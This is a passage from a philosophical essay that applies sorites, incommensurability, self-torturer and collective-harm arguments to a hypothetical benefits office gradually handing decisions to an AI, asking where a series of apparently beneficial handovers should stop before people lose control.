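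This is why the solutions to the sorites don't seem to help. Someone who thinks each comparison is true can't avoid the conclusion by denying a tolerance principle, because the principle follows from the comparisons. Zardini's restriction on chaining inferences doesn't help either, because each comparison has its own support. Asgeirsson concludes that people must either give up transitivity or revise their views about how welfare affects what is good.

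Thomas and Asgeirsson are partly talking about different sorites arguments. Asgeirsson considers the claim that a *step* is an improvement, which an official can support directly at step 60 by looking at the shorter queue. The sorites that Thomas finds in a spectrum argument is about whether a later item is better than the *first*, and direct support for that does run out. At stage 5 the official can see that the office is better than it was at stage 0, but if she still believes this at stage 90, it is probably because she has added up the steps.

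Their real disagreement is about how much the direct support proves. Asgeirsson treats it as a reason to accept that each step is an improvement, and if all 100 comparisons are true, no step is bad. Thomas thinks the same support may show only that each comparison is nearly true. Ordinary sorites arguments suggest that Thomas is right to be cautious. In a series of heads that each differ by one hair, people can look at any neighbouring pair and feel sure that one hair doesn't separate the bald from the not bald. But they can't be right about every pair, because the series runs from a head that is bald to one that isn't.

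Asgeirsson's argument works best when each step is an improvement by stipulation, as it can be in the self-torturer case. An official in an actual benefits office has no such guarantee. She usually has evidence about queues, costs and errors, and must still judge whether any improvements in these outweigh a small loss of control.

### A small loss that cancels a huge gain

The vagueness view may explain why the steps look good, but it has a strange consequence that Pummer, in *Sorites on What Matters*, calls *hypersensitivity*. A slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another. For example, someone would deserve hell instead of heaven because they uttered one more mild obscenity.

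To see how this arises in the office, suppose the 48th handover lets the AI check whether forms are complete, and that no amount of convenience could make up for it. Compare three offices:

| Office | Handovers | Weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 47 | £100 |
| B | 47 | £10,000 |
| C | 48 | £10,000 |

For claimants, B is vastly better than A. C differs from B only in who checks the forms. But if nothing can make up for the 48th handover, C is no better than A, so this clerical change cancels the whole benefit of a hundredfold increase in payments.

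Calling it indeterminate which handover has this effect does not help much, because some handover still has it. Pummer compares this to a hundred worlds that are identical in every natural respect, 99 of them very good and one not good at all. That would be just as baffling if it were indeterminate which world was not good.

Pummer thinks the analogy with ordinary sorites arguments fails for another reason too. When a pile of sand is a borderline heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two ways of describing the same pile, so an arbitrary line seems harmless. But "better than stage 0" and "not better than stage 0" seem to describe two different ways things could be. If "people are in charge" is like "heap", officials could move the boundary from 48 to 49 by redefining the phrase, and it would be odd for a vast difference in value to depend on such a redefinition.

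But a small step can be very harmful if it sets off larger changes. Pummer contrasts taking the top brick off a building with taking one from the middle, which may bring the building down. Removing the middle brick causes many other changes that together destroy the building, so it is not hypersensitive. Similarly, a handover may look minor but remove the last job in which new officials learn to judge cases. If the office later loses its ability to overrule the AI, the handover has changed much more than who checks the forms.

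The objection also assumes that convenience can grow without limit and keep mattering more. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, finds it very implausible that extra duration of pain eventually stops mattering. The equivalent assumption fails for sand, because a nearly flat layer may not become more of a heap however many grains are added. Rejecting a trade between shape and number therefore does not produce hypersensitivity. Waiting times are more like the sand than the pain, because they cannot fall below zero. If the benefit were lives saved, each as important as the last, there would be no such limit and the objection would be much stronger.

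Denying that "better than" is transitive does not easily avoid the conclusion that stage 100 could be better than stage 0. Suppose enough convenience can make up for the 60th handover when we compare stage 60 with stage 59. Pummer argues that it should then also be able to make up for that handover when we compare each of those stages with stage 0. So if stage 59 is better than stage 0, a sufficiently convenient stage 60 is too. Repeating this reasoning up to stage 100 leads to the conclusion without assuming that "better than" is transitive in general.

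Pummer concludes that spectrum arguments give at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. Temkin could reply that different factors matter in different comparisons, so a trade between neighbouring stages may be worthwhile when we compare them with each other but not when we compare them with stage 0. Pummer answers that judging the trade differently in the two comparisons is implausible even to someone who doubts transitivity. Pummer thinks every remaining option looks bad, but is open to the view that the least bad is to accept that enough hangnails would be worse than torture. In the office, this would mean accepting that enough convenience could make up for losing all control.

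### When neither stage is better

A step may also fail to be an improvement because the two stages can't be ranked. Suppose people in one office decide every case in eight weeks, while in another an AI decides in a day and people hear appeals. Perhaps neither office is better. If they were equally good, cutting the first office's wait by a day should make it better than the second, but few people would think it does.

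Philosophers call such options *incommensurable*, but they use the word in more than one sense, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. In a weak sense, no scale measures how much better one option is than the other. Oatmeal may be a better breakfast than cereal without being better by any definite amount. In a stronger sense, the options can't be ranked at all, because neither is better and they aren't equally good. Convenience and control could be incommensurable in both senses.

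Ruth Chang argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity, or being *on a par*. It applies to certain hard cases in which each option is better in some respects and there is no obvious truth about which is better overall.

One of Chang's arguments for parity moves in small steps. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, so the two are comparable. A slightly better painter than Talentlessi should also be comparable with Mozart, and so on up to Michelangelo. But Michelangelo is neither more nor less creative than Mozart, and they aren't equally creative, so a fourth relation must hold between them. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this is probably a sorites on "comparable with". Asgeirsson agrees that the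 argument fails on Zardini's logic, because in this case people lose their direct reasons for calling the painters comparable with Mozart as the series goes on.

Parity could still be possible if this argument fails, and the office case depends only on the weaker claim that some stages can't be ranked. Even that claim is controversial, since Broome attributes apparent cases of this kind to vagueness. He thinks that either one option is better or they are equally good, but it is indeterminate which.

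A single pair of neighbouring stages that can't be ranked is not enough to explain how the office ends up worse than it started, as Handfield showed for spectrum arguments in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. Suppose every handover except the 48th is an improvement. Then stage 47 is better than stage 0, stage 0 is better than stage 100, and stage 100 is better than stage 48. By transitivity, stage 47 is better than stage 48, so the two can be ranked and the 48th handover is a loss. This reasoning fails if two handovers aren't improvements.

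Parity could explain why the series fails, but it might not explain why the series is so tempting. If two neighbouring stages are on a par, we might expect people to feel torn between them, but in a spectrum argument they nearly always favour the next one. Thomas suggests combining parity with vagueness, so that it could be true that some neighbouring stages are on a par and also nearly true that each stage is better than the one before.

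Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, give a different explanation, in which incommensurability comes in degrees. They consider all the rankings a person could reasonably hold. One option is better than another if it is higher in every reasonable ranking, and almost better if it is higher in nearly all of them. Their model fits the office exactly if there are 100 reasonable rankings, one for each citizen, and each citizen thinks a different handover is the one that goes too far. A citizen who thinks the 48th handover goes too far prefers every stage before it to every stage after it, but between two stages on the same side of that handover, she prefers the more convenient one.

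If these citizens vote on the handovers separately, each handover passes by 99 votes to 1. Yet all 100 citizens think stage 100 is worse than stage 0. Each citizen's preferences are consistent, and nobody has to change her mind during the series. The result is closely related to Condorcet's paradox, in which majority votes can form a cycle even though no individual voter's preferences do.

Someone who believes in incommensurability still has to accept something close to hypersensitivity. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) argue in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* that both incommensurability and vagueness can block the typical spectrum argument, but only in a radical form, which is a significant drawback. In the office example, this could mean that after some handovers, no amount of extra convenience would make the next stage definitely better, however small the loss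 of control. Pummer finds the parity version of this idea only slightly less implausible than the version in which the small loss makes things worse.

Chang is more optimistic, arguing in *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion* that only parity preserves the plausible idea that a large gain in quantity can compensate for a small loss of quality. This is easier to accept if "compensate" means that the next stage is no worse. If it means that each stage is better than the last, transitivity brings back the original conclusion.

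### What remains of the proof

The numerical proof given earlier added up the gains and losses to show that at least one handover must lose value. How much of it survives depends on how stages compare:

| How stages compare | What follows if stage 100 is worse than stage 0 |
|---|---|
| Every stage has a value in a common unit | Some step is a loss, and the total losses exceed the total gains by a definite amount |
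| Stages have a definite ranking but no common unit | Some step is a loss, but nothing follows about its size |
| "Better" is vague, but each way of making it exact gives a complete ranking | Some step is a loss, though perhaps no particular step is definitely a loss |
| Transitivity holds, but some stages can't be ranked | Some step is not an improvement, though perhaps no step is a loss |

The last possibility is the most troubling for people who watch for bad steps. Suppose the 40th and 60th handovers each lead to a stage that can't be ranked against the one before, and the other 98 are improvements. Stages 40 to 59 can't be ranked against any stage outside that range. Every stage from 60 onwards is worse than stage 0, although no single handover made things worse. An official who blocked only handovers that made things worse would let the office continue to stage 100, while one who insisted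 on definite improvements would stop it at stage 39.

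## The self-torturer: how to choose when every next step looks better

People who run the office may find that every next handover looks better, know that the series ends badly, and still have to decide where to stop. The moral philosopher Warren Quinn described a well-known puzzle about this kind of choice in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). The puzzle is about what a person should do, so it remains even for those who are sure that a series of steps, each better than the last, can't end somewhere worse than it began.

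### A dial that only goes up

A person wears a device that passes an electric current through her body. Its dial has settings from 0 (off) to 1000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that she cannot feel the difference. Each time she turns the dial up one setting, she receives $10,000. Settings that are far apart do feel different, and she would eventually be in so much pain that she would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

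Quinn sets out the rules in a reprint of the article, *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994). Each week the self-torturer can either stay put or move up one setting, but she "may never retreat". If she moves up every week, she reaches setting 1000 in about 19 years and earns $10 million. At the start of each week she may freely try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was.

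The choice would be easy if she could turn the dial back and keep the money. She could go to 1000, collect $10 million and return to 0. Because she isn't allowed to turn it back, she has to avoid going too far. The benefits office can reverse course at first, but it gradually loses that ability as experienced officials retire, and people may not notice when it is gone.

Orthodox decision theorists would call the self-torturer irrational. They hold that a rational person always seeks the best expected result by her own preferences, and that those preferences must not run in a circle. The self-torturer's preferences do, because she prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers setting 0 to setting 1000. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, find this verdict unsatisfying because her preferences look ordinary. Most people would take a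 large sum for a barely noticeable increase in pain, but would refuse any sum for long-lasting torture.

One orthodox reply is that neighbouring settings may not be equally painful. The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, suppose that the self-torturer describes each setting many times during her trials. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next 96 percent of the time, and otherwise call them "moderately painful". She can't feel a difference on any one occasion, but the figures are evidence that the higher setting hurts a little more. She should then expect each increase to add some pain, and at some setting the added pain will outweigh another $10,000.

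Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels at the moment, in which case the statistics don't matter to her. They accept that she must be able to distinguish some neighbouring settings indirectly, by comparing both with a third, since otherwise 0 and 1000 would feel the same. But they don't think the puzzle depends on imperceptible steps. Someone could reasonably take $10,000 for a slight increase in pain that she does notice, and keep doing so until she was in agony.

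### Keeping to a stopping point chosen in advance

According to Asgeirsson's summary, Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose a stopping point before she starts and keep to it. Suppose she chooses setting 25. When she gets there, setting 26 will look better, but Quinn holds that her earlier decision binds her even when changing her mind would serve her preferences better. He calls this a "quasi-deontological" element of rationality, meaning that it works somewhat like a duty. He rejects the orthodox view, on which she should move to 26 because a rational person treats every moment as a possible new beginning.

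Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what would be wrong with the self-torturer going on to 26 and stopping there. She would have another $10,000, pain she couldn't tell apart from the pain at 25, and a result she still prefers to 0. It is hard to call this irrational merely because she had planned to stop at 25. The philosopher Michael Bratman, who also thinks she should keep to a plan, argues that she would come to regret abandoning it, because if she doesn't stop at 25, there is little reason to think she will keep to any later decision, and she should expect to slide all the way to 1000.

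Tenenbaum and Raffman see no reason for a rational person to expect that. The self-torturer controls the dial and knows that 1000 is terrible, so she can stop at 26 or another bearable setting. People often stop in time without a plan. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web could always browse for one more second, but usually goes back to work early enough to finish the memo.

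Bratman's prediction is more convincing for the office, because a legislature that stops at stage 25 doesn't control what later legislatures do. Suppose that, contrary to the invented curve used earlier, stage 26 is worth 0.5 more than stage 25, but going past the limit risks a slide to stage 100. The slide would lower the value by 112.5, so going past the limit is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 0.4 percent. Tenenbaum and Raffman can treat this risk as zero for a rational person acting alone, but a government has to take it into account.

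The self-torturer also has trouble knowing where she should stop. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that trying a setting briefly doesn't tell her what it is like to live with the pain, or how much more money would mean to her if she were both rich and suffering. From setting 0, she can't tell even roughly where it would be best to stop. Budolfson suggests that a plan like Bratman's can allow for this, because the self-torturer may revise it when she learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, examines three approaches to such cases, one of which also concerns when it is rational to revise an earlier intention.

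A legislature could treat its own limit in the same way. If five years of audits showed that officials were still catching the AI's errors, the legislature would have a new reason to raise the limit from stage 25 to stage 30. It would not have a new reason just because stage 26 looks as harmless as stage 25, since that was predictable when it set the limit.

### Aims with no exact point of failure

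Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think she needs a plan. They start from what she wants, which is to make enough money and live relatively free of pain. Each is a *vague project*, an aim that no single choice fulfils or ruins and that has no exact point of failure.

Their main example is writing a book. One Sunday at four o'clock, a writer puts down the newspaper and goes back to work, although she could have read one more article and still finished the book. The same is true of almost any other moment she spends on it. But if she had read another article every time it made no difference, she would never have written the book. Buying milk is different, because someone who passes seven shops on the way home can skip any of the first six but must stop at the seventh if she has skipped the rest. The writer never reaches a point like that, because she can skip any particular minute of typing and still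 finish.

According to Tenenbaum and Raffman, a person with a vague project is required to do enough over the whole period to complete it. She is also permitted to work on it at particular moments, even if doing something else would be better when she considers that moment alone. She can therefore be irrational over a whole year without making an irrational choice on any day.

The self-torturer can rationally refuse the next $10,000 because she wants a relatively pain-free life, even though the offer is worth accepting on its own. She wouldn't make enough money if she refused every offer, so she should wait until later in the series to refuse. She is rational if she stops at any setting that leaves her with enough money and not too much pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that any one of these settings is best. They add that someone who wanted as much money as possible and no pain at all would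 have to revise her aims, because she couldn't achieve both.

The permission depends on the offers coming in a series. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the dial's settings. Researchers offer him a large sum for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. He should accept, or at least may, because no further offers will follow. They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier increases and doesn't expect any more. He accepts every offer and ends up in agony, yet none of his choices seems irrational given what he knew.

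Remaining a self-governing people is plausibly a vague project, since no single handover or refusal in the office decides whether it succeeds. On this account, an official can refuse step 26 without finding anything wrong with it, because people have to stop somewhere while they still govern themselves, and they are allowed to stop here. A supplier who calls it irrational to refuse an improvement is treating the handover like Barry's injection. That comparison is fair only if no further handovers are likely.

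The account works less well for institutions whose leaders change. It permits refusal at any step but doesn't require it at a particular one. Ten successive ministers could each accept ten handovers to AI, together taking the office to stage 100, and most of them could truthfully say that there was still time to stop. Ministers who know little about earlier handovers, or about how many more the supplier has planned, are in the amnesiac's position. The requirement to stop somewhere is useful only if someone keeps track of the whole series.

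The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether people have such projects. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded rather than vague, so there is no blurred threshold at which someone has avoided enough pain. If self-government is also graded, every loss of it counts, and the office should look for the stage where the losses begin to outweigh the benefits. Self-government seems to be partly graded and partly a matter of having enough. People can have more or less influence over how an official treats a late form, but if they lose the ability to dismiss the AI, they may be unable to recover anything else they have handed over.

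### When a step stops being worth its price

Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the orthodox view. He thinks the self-torturer needs no special permission to refuse an improvement, because at some point the next step is no longer an improvement. That point is vague, so the puzzle is a sorites about when a step stops being worth taking.

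He begins with an exact case. A shepherd named John wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before night falls in ten hours. He needs 15 stones, and each takes half an hour to move, so he can watch television for two and a half hours before he has to start. If he does whatever is best at each point, he will start then and finish on time. Now suppose it is vague how many stones make a cairn. It is then also vague when John has to start. The tolerance principle then implies that waiting a little longer never matters, and if John acts on it he will never build the cairn.

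Elson models the self-torturer in a similar way. Each setting adds money worth 5 units of value, while the harm from pain grows by about a third with each setting. The net value peaks at about 32.5 at setting 10 and is negative by setting 16. Real preferences are less exact, so the peak becomes a zone where it is borderline whether the next step is worth taking. Elson concludes that the self-torturer should stop somewhere in that zone. If she does, it is indeterminate whether she has done as well as possible, but if she stops anywhere else, she definitely hasn't.

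In the earlier example with uncertain weights, the office's best stage lies somewhere between 20 and 40. Elson would advise picking a stage in that range, but some are safer than others. Depending on the weight, stage 40 could be worth up to 10 less than the best stage, and stage 20 up to 5 less. Stage 28 is never worth more than 2 less than the best, so a legislature that can't settle how much control matters still has a reason to choose a stage close to 28.

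Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the puzzle is just a sorites, because the self-torturer is deciding whether each increase in pain is worth $10,000, not where bearable pain ends. Elson agrees, and says the vagueness is in that comparison. Asgeirsson sides with Tenenbaum and Raffman, for the reasons given earlier.

Budolfson describes a case that causes more trouble for the orthodox view. Someone knows that she is at the best setting, and she gets one final offer of $10,000 to go up by one. On the orthodox view she must refuse, because the next setting is worse. Yet accepting seems reasonable, since she would hardly notice the extra pain and would certainly notice the money. Elson also sets aside the version in which the increases are completely imperceptible. He admits that refusing the money is hard to justify in that version, and thinks nobody has yet fully explained the puzzle.

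### Polluting a little more each year

The puzzle also applies to groups. *Choosing Well* (Andreou, 2023) lists environmental destruction alongside overeating and saving too little as terrible results that people voluntarily inch toward. Each step seems trivial. Ignoring trivial effects can lead to disaster, even though it sounds sensible, because "big stuff is made of small stuff".

A town might let its factory release slightly more smoke each year in return for higher wages. Nobody could smell the difference between one year's air and the next, but after a few decades the townspeople would be ill and would gladly give back the extra wages to have clean air again. This could happen even if everyone in the town breathed the same air, received the same wages and wanted the same things, so a group can harm itself in this way even when its members' interests don't conflict.

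Economists would tell the town to allow more pollution only until the harm from another unit outweighs the benefit. Budolfson thinks defenders of orthodox theory can likewise say that the self-torturer should advance only until another unit of pain outweighs another $10,000. Andreou rejects this solution because she thinks it can be rational to prefer every setting to the one before it and still prefer setting 0 to setting 1000.

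Her own solution relies on people also sorting outcomes into categories, such as "good" and "terrible". Under the resulting rule, which Thoma (2024) explains in *Preferences*, a series of choices should not leave a person in a worse category than she could have reached, unless something unexpected happens. The self-torturer must therefore stop while her situation is still good, even though she would prefer the next setting. No single increase takes her from a clearly good setting to a clearly worse category, so the rule has to apply to the series as a whole. In the office, legislators who disagree about whether stage 31 is better than stage 30 may still agree that stage 30 is good and stage 90 terrible. If so, they should not let the series reach stage 90.

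Thoma doubts that the categories are needed. Once we judge whole series of choices, a person's preferences may be enough to rule out the bad endings. Thoma suggests a rule from the theory of tournaments, which excludes an option if some other option beats it and also beats everything it beats. In the earlier example, a minister whose ranking of offices A, B and C runs in a circle pays £3 million to end up back at A. Having A without paying beats having A after paying, and also beats everything that having A after paying beats. The rule therefore excludes paying to end up at A, but allows A, B and C themselves. It also excludes agony at setting 1000, because a low setting with a fair amount of money beats both that outcome and anything that outcome beats.

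Both rules tell people which endings to avoid, but people following them may still not know when to stop. Budolfson argues that the self-torturer often can't tell whether she is near the best setting until she has passed most of the good ones. He recommends that she continue until she can tell she has passed the best setting, then stop. He compares this with a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. A player who stays in earns $10,000 on each day before the day with that number and loses $100 on each day from then on. She should keep playing until she first loses money.

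That is good advice for the game because going too far costs only $100. In the office, going too far could do far more harm. On the invented curve, people who notice a decline only when the value has fallen 5 below its peak will stop at stage 41, which is still worth about 7. If they don't notice until it has fallen by 20, they will stop at stage 57, which is worth minus 8. By then they may also depend on the AI for the figures that would reveal the decline. Waiting for clear evidence is reasonable only while people can still recognise it and go back.

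### Where the office differs from the dial

The office's choice is easier than the self-torturer's if its handovers are large enough to notice. When the AI takes over fraud decisions, claimants and officials know that something has changed and can check what happens to the people it accuses. They can weigh a definite loss against the savings, whereas the self-torturer feels no difference between neighbouring settings. A noticeable step can also provide a natural stopping place. A legislature might let the AI check forms but not hear appeals, and that limit would be much easier to defend than a limit of 25 handovers instead of 26.

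On the other hand, the office can't try its later stages in advance. The self-torturer can feel setting 1000 in her first week and then return to 0, but nobody can try stage 100 for a week, because stage 100 is by definition irreversible. A pilot could let the AI make all 100 kinds of decision while experienced officials stood by. This would test the AI's decisions, but it wouldn't show what happens to a country in which no official knows how to make them. People therefore have less evidence than the self-torturer does about where the bad stages begin, and they need that evidence to choose a stopping point in advance, an acceptable range or a borderline zone.

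The self-torturer also knows what each advance will do, while the effects of a handover are uncertain. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer, so every cigarette offers the same trade of pleasure against risk. If the smoker's preferences stay the same, orthodox theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman think it can also be rational to smoke a few cigarettes and quit.

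The office might face risks of this kind. If each handover has an independent 1 percent chance of creating a system that nobody can remove, the total risk is 22 percent after 25 handovers and 63 percent after all 100. If every handover also brings the same benefit, the borderline zone that Elson describes may not exist, because the balance of risk and benefit never gets worse from one step to the next. People could still decide in advance how much total risk they will accept, as Quinn's approach suggests, or stop once they have gained enough, as Tenenbaum and Raffman would allow.

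Finally, the self-torturer is one person, who receives the money, feels the pain and controls the dial. In the office, taxpayers may receive most of the savings while claimants lose the chance to appeal to a person, and a minister who stays for two years decides. The next handover may look better to some of them and worse to others. The minister also can't decide for everyone else who is making handovers. Each office, company and country may stop at a stage that would be harmless if it were the only one making handovers, and people could still lose control of their future.

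## Harm that no single step seems to contain

The self-torturer bears all the effects of her choices, but when people hand decisions to AI, part of the harm often falls on others, in amounts that nobody notices. Someone who compares only the stages just before and after a step can easily leave this harm out. A series of acceptable steps may then end badly because people have added up the effects wrongly, even if "better than" is transitive and has no vague boundary.

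### The harmless torturers

The chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) is about errors people make in working out the effects of what they do. Its best-known example begins in the "Bad Old Days", when a thousand torturers each had one victim. Each torturer turned the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim could not feel the difference that any one turn made, but by the end he was in severe pain. In the second version, the torturers, whom Parfit now calls the Harmless Torturers, each press a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

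The torturers are plainly acting wrongly, and Parfit offers two explanations. One is that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. He thinks a pain is worse if the person minds it more, and people can be slightly mistaken about how much they mind. Each torturer therefore makes a thousand people suffer very slightly more, which adds up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person.

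Parfit supports this with an example about benefits. A thousand wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and a thousand helpers each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share it equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to feel. If a benefit nobody can feel is no benefit, then once the cart holds 100 pints, the 101st does nothing for anyone's thirst, nor does the 102nd, and so on. By transitivity, a man who drinks a whole pint is no better off than one who drinks a tenth of a pint. That is absurd, so either some benefits are imperceptible or "at least as bad as" is not transitive for pain. Parfit keeps transitivity and so accepts that some benefits are imperceptible.

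Parfit's other explanation is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither gunman makes a difference given what the other does, but together they kill him. Parfit adds that the group who do the harm is the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Without this limit, any bystander would be counted too, because the gunmen and the bystander could also have prevented the death by all acting differently.

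The two explanations lead to different conclusions about a torturer who comes to work alone. Natural causes have already left the victims in as much pain as 500 turns of the switch would. He presses the button once. If the others acted wrongly only because they belonged to a group, he does nothing wrong. Parfit thinks he acts wrongly, because it can't matter whether the rest of the pain comes from other people or from nature.

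In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups altogether. He had come to think that the effects of single acts are always enough to explain what people should do. He argued that even identifying the members of a harmful group requires looking at single acts, because people whose acts have no effect must be left out. He also argued that a harm is equally bad whether it falls on one person or is spread thinly over many, as long as the total is the same and the victims end up in the same condition. He suggested judging an act with thinly spread effects by imagining that they all fall on one person.

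Suppose a handover to AI at the benefits office raises each claimant's chance of wrongly losing a payment, with nobody able to restore it, by 1 in 100,000. No claimant could detect the change, but if the office has a million claimants, about ten of them will lose their payments because of it. An official who would never sign an order to cut off ten named people might sign this handover without much thought. On Parfit's view, her act is no better than choosing ten victims, though she may deserve less blame because harming people face to face takes a more callous character.

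An unnoticed loss of agency is easier to believe in than an unnoticed increase in pain, which many people doubt is possible. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, denies that pain can increase imperceptibly but allows that other parts of well-being may change imperceptibly. A claimant who could once appeal to twelve officials and can now appeal to eleven has a slightly smaller chance of a hearing, whether or not she knows it. Parfit's first explanation therefore works better for the office than for the torturers, if agency matters apart from how it feels.

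### Must some act make a difference?

An official might reply that each handover does no harm and that only the total is harmful. *Perceiving Imperceptible Harms* uses the name "ex nihilo" (Latin for "out of nothing") for the general claim that a series of changes can leave things worse although no single change alters their value. This would be impossible if every stage had a value on a single scale, because changes of zero add up to zero.

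Kagan argues that it is impossible for pain too, and he doesn't need a scale to show it. Suppose a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine. His argument has four steps:

1. With every switch off, the victim says he is not in pain. With all 1,000 on, he says he is.
2. If two neighbouring states feel the same to him, he gives the same answer in both.
3. If all neighbouring states felt the same, he would therefore give the same answer at 1,000 as at 0, which he doesn't.
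4. So at least one switch makes a difference to how he feels.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied in 2011. According to Venkatesh's summary of the exchange in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023), she holds that a sorites is a paradox to confront, not a way to refute an opponent. She thinks any thresholds in the thirsty men's relief are vague, so a single extra pint never makes the difference between reaching one and missing it.

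The second step in Kagan's argument is the doubtful one. The inspector described earlier must change her answer at some handover, but the change doesn't prove that this handover differed from the others. Kagan can reply that the victim, unlike the inspector, is reporting his own feelings, and that a difference in his spontaneous reports is good evidence that he feels something different. This reply makes his argument fairly strong for pain, but the argument doesn't carry over to the question of who is in charge.

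Kagan, like Tenenbaum and Raffman, concedes that the victim may notice the difference between two states only by comparing both with a third. For example, state 66 might feel the same as state 0 while state 67 feels different. Someone who only compares each state with the one before it could therefore miss a real change, however carefully she looks.

Kagan thinks that in real cases, most acts make no difference but one makes a large difference. He calls these *triggering* cases. A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25, so most purchases change nothing and one in 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so on average her purchase causes one chicken to suffer. More generally, if a set of acts together does more harm than good and each act is equally likely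 to trigger the harm, each does more harm than good on average.

Suppose that each of the office's 100 handovers brings a benefit of 1, and that one of them, equally likely to be any of the 100, causes harm of 200 by destroying the public's ability to take back the rest. Each handover then has an expected harm of 2, twice its benefit. An official who says that her handover is probably harmless is right, but approving it is still a bad bet. If auditors could confirm after each handover that the harmful one hadn't happened yet, a long run of successes would be a reason for more caution, because the harmful one would have to be among those that remained. After 50 safe handovers, the 51st would have a 1 in 50 chance of being the harmful one and an expected harm of 4.

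These averages apply only to someone who has no idea where the trigger is. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day could buy the 67th without causing any harm, because 67 is not a multiple of 25. Venkatesh notes Budolfson's objection that people are often fairly sure their own act won't reach a threshold. An official who knows that plenty of experienced staff remain can be fairly sure of this at step 5, but it would be harder to be sure at step 80.

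### Helping without making a difference

Kagan and his critics mostly assume that an act's effects can count for or against it only if the act might make a difference. Nefsky rejects this. According to Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Nefsky denies that an act that makes no difference to an outcome can only be superfluous in bringing it about. She thinks a person who pours a pint into the cart can help to relieve the men's thirst even if no man would be any thirstier without that pint.

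However, Nefsky (2016), in a short summary of her work in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes contributions that make progress towards an outcome from those that don't. Parfit's example of the water cart fits this distinction. Adding a pint to a full cart is pointless because a pint overflows, but adding one to a half-empty cart brings the men closer to relief. By the same reasoning, a handover can help to end public control without being the one that ends it.

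Someone might instead have reason to pour in the water because doing so makes them part of a group that does good. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that this can't be the whole explanation. If pouring in a pint is useless, it is hard to see how it counts as doing one's part in relieving thirst. If it counts because it expresses concern, a person could express the same concern by holding up a banner and keeping the water. An official who gives speeches about human dignity while signing every handover is similarly expressing concern without helping.

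Wieland and van Oeveren propose, more simply, that people take part in a group's result whenever they add to whatever produces it, such as the water in the cart. Nefsky replies that such an addition can still be useless. She imagines two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars and gives no change. If the machine already contains eight dollars, someone who adds a ninth and presses the button gets no more food. Nefsky concludes that an account of why people should contribute has to show how a contribution can influence the outcome.

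Her own account faces a similar question, which Fanciullo raises. If the men will feel exactly the same with or without a pint, it isn't obvious what the person who gives it up has achieved. One recent answer is that the person changes how *secure* an outcome is, or roughly how much else would have to change to prevent it. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2022), in *Reasons for action*, base reasons for acting on this idea. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* extends it to harms with no sharp threshold, and argues that people have some reason not to make a harm more secure even if their act doesn't settle whether the harm happens or straightforwardly change its probability.

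Security, meaning how hard a change is to undo, is a natural measure for a loss of control. Suppose people keep control as long as officials can decide at least 50 of the 100 kinds of case. After 70 handovers, officials can decide only 30, so they would have to relearn 20 to regain control. The 71st handover comes after control is lost, but it raises that number to 21, which makes the loss harder to undo.

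### Three ways to miss a loss

The philosophers in this debate mostly discuss effects too small to notice. People can also miss a loss because it affects somebody else, or because its size depends on steps already taken.

Each of these errors needs its own correction. Better measurement, or a comparison with a much earlier stage, can reveal an effect too small to notice. Neither helps someone who measures only her own situation when the harm falls on her neighbours. And if each handover does more damage when the AI already makes more of the decisions, as on the invented curve used earlier, even a complete survey of everyone affected by the first handover won't show how much damage the fiftieth will do.

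All three can occur in one handover. When an AI takes over checking medical evidence, today's claimants may notice nothing. The harm may fall on future claimants, who will need officials trained in that work. It will be greater if the AI already hears the appeals.

### When everyone else shares the cost

When people's choices also harm others, a series of individual gains can leave everybody worse off, even if every effect is easy to measure. Suppose a thousand people can each let an AI deal with the benefits office for them. Each person who delegates gains 5 units from the time saved. But she also stops learning how the rules work and noticing when they go wrong, which harms each of the thousand people by 0.01 units. If all of them delegate, each person gains 5 units but loses 10.

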